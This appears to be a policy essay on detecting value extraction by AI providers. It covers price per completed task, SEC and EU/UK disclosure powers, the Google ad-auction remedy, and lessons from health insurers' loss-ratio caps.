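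Hidden reasoning is harder to check, because customers pay for text they never see. In *CoIn* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues proposed that a provider commit to a coded fingerprint of each hidden token, so that an independent auditor could check the count and test samples of the text for relevance to the question. In experiments, their method caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but it works only if the provider agrees to take part.

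In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that uses cryptography to prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model itself. According to Sacra, Anthropic has no plans to use it in its own products. A provider that adopted a similar system would find it very hard to secretly substitute another model, and a provider that refused after a rival had adopted one would face questions about why.

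### The price of a finished task

Many of these hidden changes would show up in a single figure, which is what it costs a customer to get a fixed piece of work done:

price per completed task = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a tester has a set of bugs to fix and gives them to the same provider's main model in January and June.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $5.00 | $4.00 |
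| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Attempts that succeed | 80% | 75% |
| Price per completed task | $0.63 | $0.80 |

The list price falls by 20%, but the customer pays 28% more for each bug fixed. This calculation assumes that somebody notices each failure and that the only cost of trying again is the tokens. In practice, a failed attempt also takes up a developer's time, so the true increase would be larger.

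This measure does better on the four tests than anything else in this section. It moves as soon as a provider changes its rates, its cache, its model or the number of tokens it bills, long before a customer's yearly budget would reveal a problem. Outsiders can run it for a few thousand dollars without the provider's help. A provider that recognised the test could give it special treatment, but this is hard to do if the testers keep their tasks secret, replace some of them regularly and use ordinary accounts. The measure would miss private discounts, and for subscriptions the testers would have to divide the monthly fee by the number of tasks they could finish before reaching the limit.

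Price per task does not reliably separate extraction from harmless causes. It can rise because chips are scarce, and it can fall for years while a provider keeps most of its savings, as happened in cloud computing. Posted token prices have the same weakness and are much easier to get around, while revenue per computing dollar changes whenever the company changes its training budget. Gross margin on serving is a better guide to where the savings go, especially alongside profit in dollars. But outsiders have seen only fragments of it, and costs can easily fall outside it, as OpenAI's $527 million shows.

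Comparing providers would help make up for the missing cost data. If a chip shortage pushes up the price per task, it should do so at several companies at about the same time. If one provider's price per task stops falling while its rivals' keep falling, and its customers stay, then either its work is better in ways the tasks don't capture or those customers find it hard to leave. Testers could help distinguish these explanations by running the same tasks through an open-weight model on rented machines, where many hosts compete and the price should stay close to the cost of serving. The open model won't match the strongest closed ones, so the size of the price gap is weak evidence on its own. A gap that widened on tasks both could complete would be worth investigating, and the price cuts of 2026 make that year a sensible baseline.

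## Which numbers AI firms could be required to publish

Anyone with a few thousand dollars can measure what an AI provider charges for a finished task, but only the provider knows what the task cost to serve, how many of its answers came with an ad, and how many customers moved their work elsewhere. Several groups want AI companies to report more of what they know, and some existing laws could require them to.

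### The case for reporting operating figures

O'Reilly and Strauss make this case through the AI Disclosures Project, a research programme at SSRC. The project's *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets* uses Doctorow's term "enshittification" and warns that without "transparency about operating metrics" nobody will know that AI systems have begun the same decline until it is too late. Operating metrics are the numbers managers use to run a business, such as ads shown per user or the share of customers who cancel.

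In an essay reprinted in *One Year Later* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025), O'Reilly describes how American accountants standardised practices that businesses already used after the 1929 stock market crash. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to report regularly in a standard form, but left the details to the accountants. He wants AI companies to agree on common measures in the same way. Some measures would go to auditors in confidence and others to the public, but he leaves open which.

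The comparison with accounting is imperfect because accountants were standardizing centuries of existing practice and all counted in dollars. OpenAI has shown ads in ChatGPT for only ten months, and ad load in a conversation has at least four plausible definitions. The essay's new foreword says the project "didn't get very far initially" in finding a standard language. Project members have since turned to the logs and dashboards that technology companies already keep, which regulators could inspect without asking for new reports.

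Even mature disclosure rules can leave out important figures. In 2021 Strauss, O'Reilly, Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins argued in a policy report that the rules for US annual reports help large technology companies conceal their market power. Amazon, for example, included its advertising revenue in a category called "other" until early 2022, about six years after it launched its marketplace advertising business. It then reported about $31 billion in advertising revenue for 2021.

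### What companies tell investors about AI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed American companies to file an annual report called a 10-K, quarterly reports called 10-Qs, and an 8-K within four business days of certain important events. For *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 8-Ks about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025.

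Nearly all of the filings concerned business ventures and results, such as licensing deals and contracts for computing, and few dealt with risks. Strauss and colleagues used a small language model to classify the tone of 7,440 filings, and it rated two thirds as positive. Companies most often used a voluntary catch-all category, which suggests that they don't know where AI events belong. The largest companies made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and 12 from Meta in almost three years.

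The positive tone of these filings is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. Companies have to file an 8-K when they sign a major agreement, but the form has no category for an AI failure, so the filings would be mostly good news even if companies hid nothing.

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add such a category, modelled on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks, and to require a section on AI in the annual 10-K. Their definition of a reportable incident includes losing access to an essential model from another company. A listed company in Windsurf's position would have had to tell its investors within days. They also suggest that a company consider filing when measures such as click-through rates, purchases or time spent on its service differ sharply from past levels. An assistant that suddenly showed many more ads might meet that test. But they don't propose that companies report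 ad load, commissions or how many customers leave.

*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that the non-profit Partnership on AI published in July, is less directly relevant. It is voluntary, creates no new standard and covers governance, strategy, risk management and metrics. It describes metrics for AI's effects as "in the early stages of development" and says many of those effects are not suited to being expressed in numbers. The draft suggests that companies report revenue, operating costs, safety incidents and where they depend on outside model providers. Disclosing that dependence could help investors spot a customer that cannot easily leave its provider.

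### How far US securities law reaches

A listed company must disclose material information, which is information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Extraction can meet that standard because higher fees are good news for shareholders, rather than because it harms customers. It can also do serious harm without being material. If a provider with $80 billion in revenue doubled the bills of 200 small developers from $50,000 to $100,000 a year each, the extra $10 million would be about 0.01% of its revenue. Investors would hardly notice, though some of the developers might close.

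Companies must also report results separately for each large segment of their business. Under US accounting rules, a segment is generally large if it makes up at least 10% of the company's revenue, profit or assets. That is how outsiders came to see AWS's profits. But a part of the business only counts as a segment if top managers review it separately, so a company's internal organisation affects what it publishes. If OpenAI were a listed company, its advertising, at about 5% of revenue, might stay below the 10% threshold for years while ad load rose.

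Under SEC guidance from 2020, a company that chooses to publish an operating measure should define it, explain how it calculates it and disclose any change in the method. This would help with a figure like Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing, which depends on what the company counts as computing. But the guidance doesn't require a company to keep publishing a measure, and Netflix stopped reporting its quarterly subscriber numbers in 2025.

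None of these reporting duties applies to OpenAI while its shares don't trade publicly. American companies once had to start reporting at 500 shareholders. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and left employees paid in shares out of the count. Hundreds of investors who pool their money in one special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the shares, count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind each vehicle and requiring a company to report once it has raised, for example, $1 billion privately. Anthropic listed a year after they wrote, so the change would now matter most for OpenAI.

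Meanwhile, the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let companies replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. The new form would contain the same kinds of information as a 10-Q but cover six months (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). A company could choose half-yearly reporting by ticking a box, even on the document it files to go public (Orrick, *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies*, 2026).

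Longer reporting periods would average out the changes that a warning depends on. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.08 in the second, but a half-year report would have shown a single figure of about $1.80. The third quarter's fall would not have appeared separately.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, would accept less frequent reports if companies had to announce important events more fully. That exchange looks unlikely for now. Law360 reported in November, in *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*, that the SEC also wants companies to reveal less about executives' pay. Behar (2026), in *A one-person quorum*, criticises a rule change that lets a single commissioner act for the whole SEC while the agency cuts what investors can learn.

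### Google's auctions as a trial of forced disclosure

A court can order disclosure when the SEC won't. Judge Mehta found that Google had raised ad prices through adjustments advertisers couldn't see, and his remedy is meant "to prevent Google from increasing prices by secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions", as quoted by The Current.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets up a committee of technical experts to oversee Google. Google must regularly give the committee and the government a list of changes to its auctions for search text ads. For each change, it must include its public announcement or explain why the public doesn't need one. The government can challenge any announcement it finds inadequate. Google doesn't have to disclose trade secrets, or report experiments on part of its traffic until it adopts the result.

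The same rule would suit ChatGPT's ad auction, where OpenAI could raise the winner's price by raising the runner-up's score, as Google did. With an announcement, advertisers would at least know why their bills had gone up.

The exemption for experiments would let a company charge 10% more on a fifth of its traffic for a year and call it a test, raising average prices by 2% without any announcement. Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*, worry more generally that Google could formally follow the order while designing its systems in ways that weaken it. Some contributors to their report work for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine with an interest in strict enforcement.

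The order has also been slow to take effect. The government sued in 2020, and the judgment came five years later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the first three committee members started full work only on 30 March. By 4 May the government had not proposed which auction changes Google must report, and the two sides were still negotiating the committee's access to Google's code. The judge had expected the committee to need a year of the six-year term to get going. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

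### Powers in the EU, the UK and at the FTC

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish a searchable archive of the ads they have shown. Each entry gives the ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The requirement applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. If the Commission designated only the search feature, ads beside ordinary chat answers might not have to be included.

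An archive also wouldn't reveal ad load. An ad that reached a million people could have appeared to each of them once or ten times, and the archive doesn't record how many answers had no ad. Researchers would also need the company to report how many answers it gave in each country.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission can designate a very large platform as a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must then tell each advertiser, daily and free of charge, what the advertiser paid for each ad and, if the publisher agrees, what the publisher received. With both figures, an advertiser could calculate the platform's take rate, but the public wouldn't see it. The Act covers virtual assistants, which arguably include ChatGPT now that it runs other companies' apps, but OpenAI doesn't have to disclose these figures unless the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper.

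A 2019 EU regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms. A platform must normally give them 15 days' notice of new terms, explain what determines its rankings, and give reasons 30 days before it closes an account. The regulation probably wouldn't have helped Windsurf, which bought Anthropic's models to use in its own product and found its own customers. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

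Europe's sustainability reporting standards could reach further than American securities law because they cover a company's effects on people as well as its finances. Partnership on AI notes that none of the standards covers AI specifically. A company would have to report its AI's effects as a separate topic if it judged them to be material, so disclosure would depend largely on the company's own judgement.

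In the UK, the CMA can impose conduct requirements on a firm that it has given strategic market status, including duties to trade on fair terms and to give users clear information. It gave Google that status for search in October 2025. The status covers the AI summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA can also order such a firm to run a test. For instance, it could require Google to show fewer ads to a random group of British users for a year and report how their behaviour changed. This is the only power described here that could, without a lawsuit, produce evidence as good as Google's internal study of lower search quality.

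The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, how their companion chatbots make money from users' engagement, among other things. The FTC cannot publish trade secrets or confidential business figures, so the public usually gets only a report that combines the companies' answers, much later. An inquiry into social media and video services that began in December 2020 led to a report in September 2024, when a warning based on the 2020 figures would have been out of date.

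Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to clearly label ads in conversations and disclose any sponsorship, and it bars suppliers from using what people tell the chatbot to choose or customise ads. These rules govern individual ads, so a company could follow them and still double the number it shows. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots doesn't concern advertising, but it offers a more useful precedent. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A bill on chatbot advertising could similarly require yearly counts of ads shown and answers given.

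### Six numbers and who could demand them

| Number | Already public | What could compel it | Who should see it | How a company could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take rate | Rates that merchants and reporters reveal | EU gatekeeper rules; an FTC order | The public sees the average; each seller sees its own charges | Move the charge into advertising, or count sales that pay no fee |
| Ad load in conversations | Occasional figures on how many users see ads | EU ad archive plus a count of answers; UK conduct requirement; a state law | The public, by country and plan | Use larger ads or longer sponsored chats, or broaden what counts as a purchase question |
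| Price per completed task | Token prices and outside tests | No law needed for the tests; a conduct requirement could demand notice of model and cache changes | The public | Recognise the test and treat it better |
| Serving margin | Anthropic's prospectus; leaked accounts for OpenAI | SEC rules for listed companies; an FTC order | The public sees yearly totals; a regulator sees each product | Move computing costs between serving and research |
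| Terms for dependent businesses | Posted terms and individual disputes | UK conduct requirement; an FTC order | A regulator sees contracts; the public sees totals | Keep the terms but slow the service |
| Switching | Anthropic's contracted revenue and retention | UK conduct requirement; an FTC order | The public sees the share of spending that moves; a regulator sees contracts | Count a customer that sends 1% of its work to a rival as free to leave |

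A publication requirement would be most useful for ad load and serving margin, which outsiders can't measure. It would be less useful for commissions, because the press would soon learn of a new one once thousands of merchants had to pay it.

A number for switching is the hardest to define. A free transfer of data, like the one the CMA obtained from the cloud companies, is easy to verify. The share of customers that move is more informative, but a provider sees only its own sales and may not know whether a customer that spends less has gone to a rival or has less work. A regulator could combine several providers' records to find out.

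### What happened when insurers had to meet a ratio

Requiring a company to meet a ratio, rather than only publish it, can have unintended effects. Since 2011 American health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims for individuals and small groups, and 85% for large groups. An insurer that collects $100 from individual customers and pays $79 in claims must refund them $1. The minimum in effect caps gross margin, leaving at most 20% or 15% of premiums for administration and profit. It was meant to lower premiums.

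Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, used yearly data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had typically been below the minimum medical loss ratio with insurers that had already met it. Those below the minimum raised their ratios by roughly the amount they had been short, almost entirely by paying more in claims, while premiums hardly changed. Claims rose about 7% in the individual market and about 2% in the group market, though the group estimate is imprecise.

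The rule explains why claims rose. An insurer with $79 in claims gains nothing by keeping them below $80, because it must refund the difference, but it still pays the full cost of negotiating with hospitals and checking bills. Relabelling office costs as medical ones can't explain the rise, because administrative spending fell only a little, far less than claims rose.

Customers may still have gained something. Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase had probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs. Cicala and colleagues make no claim about whether people were better off overall. But the ratio alone would have overstated customers' gain. Zhao notes that the average in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016, which looks like a steadily better deal. Other parts of the same reform changed that market from 2014, so the minimum may account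 for only some of the rise.

An AI provider under a margin cap would face a similar choice. Suppose it charges $100 for work that costs $15 to serve, and a regulator caps its gross margin at 60%.

| | Before the cap | Cuts its price | Lets costs rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $37.50 | $100 |
| Cost of serving | $15 | $15 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Left for training and everything else | $85 | $22.50 | $60 |

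The provider keeps far more by letting its costs rise than by cutting its price. A lower price would bring in more work, but the provider would need almost 2.7 times as much work to keep more that way. It could raise its costs by using a larger model or longer reasoning than the job needs, which customers might or might not value. It could also count some research computing as serving, which would be easier than relabelling was for insurers because the same chips do both.

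Insurers faced a fixed minimum and compulsory refunds, so their response doesn't show what publication alone would do. A provider that only had to publish its margin would have less reason to waste money, though it would still have some if politicians or journalists treated a particular percentage as the sign of exploitation. A safer rule would set no target and would require providers to publish revenue and serving costs in dollars beside the percentage. A company that padded its costs would then have to show the extra spending.

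### Secrets, collusion and small firms

Providers can fairly call their serving costs a trade secret. If a rival learned that one model cost 50 cents per million tokens to serve, it could estimate how efficient the provider's chips and software were, and how far the provider could cut its price. A yearly total across dozens of models would reveal much less, and Anthropic has already published one to sell its shares. The cost of serving each model should go only to a regulator.

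Collusion is a stronger objection because it could make customers worse off. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because each producer could now see when another offered a secret discount and respond at once. AI providers already post their API prices, so publishing those again would change little. But a provider can use private discounts to quietly win a rival's customers, so a rule should require only the yearly average of those discounts and never the details of individual deals. Delaying publication by several months would further reduce the risk of collusion, but the warning would also come later.

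A regulator could exempt every provider below a certain number of users or amount of revenue, as the EU already does for its ad archive. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that transparency rules fall hardest on start-ups, which may not even have a lawyer. Under a uniform rule, a report that costs $2 million a year to prepare would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, and 0.005% of OpenAI's. A start-up with a few thousand customers also has little power to extract value from them. Large providers would already have most of the figures on their internal dashboards.

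### Compelled speech and unread reports

American courts limit what the government can force a company to publish. Perault writes that a required commercial disclosure is legally safest when it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation, because it forced them to express views on contested subjects. The court also rejected a requirement that companies assess the risks their services posed to children. According to Perault, it held in the second case that the limits apply even when only the government sees the report, so sending figures to a regulator in confidence wouldn't avoid them.

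Most of the numbers considered here are easier to defend than those reports. In the content moderation case, the court contrasted opinions with the terms of an actual or proposed transaction, and a commission or a price is one of those terms. A count of ads is a fact, though a company might dispute which questions count as purchases. A law would be easier to defend if it required total ads and total answers and left researchers to estimate the rest. It would be much harder to defend if it made a provider state whether its customers could leave, or whether its profits were fair.

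Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each model, with items such as its release date, languages, terms of service and results on standard benchmarks. This would help people choose a model but not notice a turn to extraction, because nothing on his list changes when a provider raises a fee or shows more ads. The sheet could also list the current price and the number of ads per 100 answers, which are just as factual.

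Disclosure can work even though hardly anyone reads company reports, because one analyst who compares two years of accounts can alert everyone else. Strauss and colleagues would make this easier by requiring machine-readable labels, so that software could compare companies.

Someone still has to act on the comparison. Amazon had published AWS's profits for about seven years before Ofcom began to study the cloud market. A disclosure law could name a regulator and require it to explain publicly, within six months of a sharp change in a figure, what it thinks caused the change. A company near that trigger might still try to smooth its numbers, but it would have less reason to waste money avoiding a review than avoiding a cap, because a review would cost it much less.
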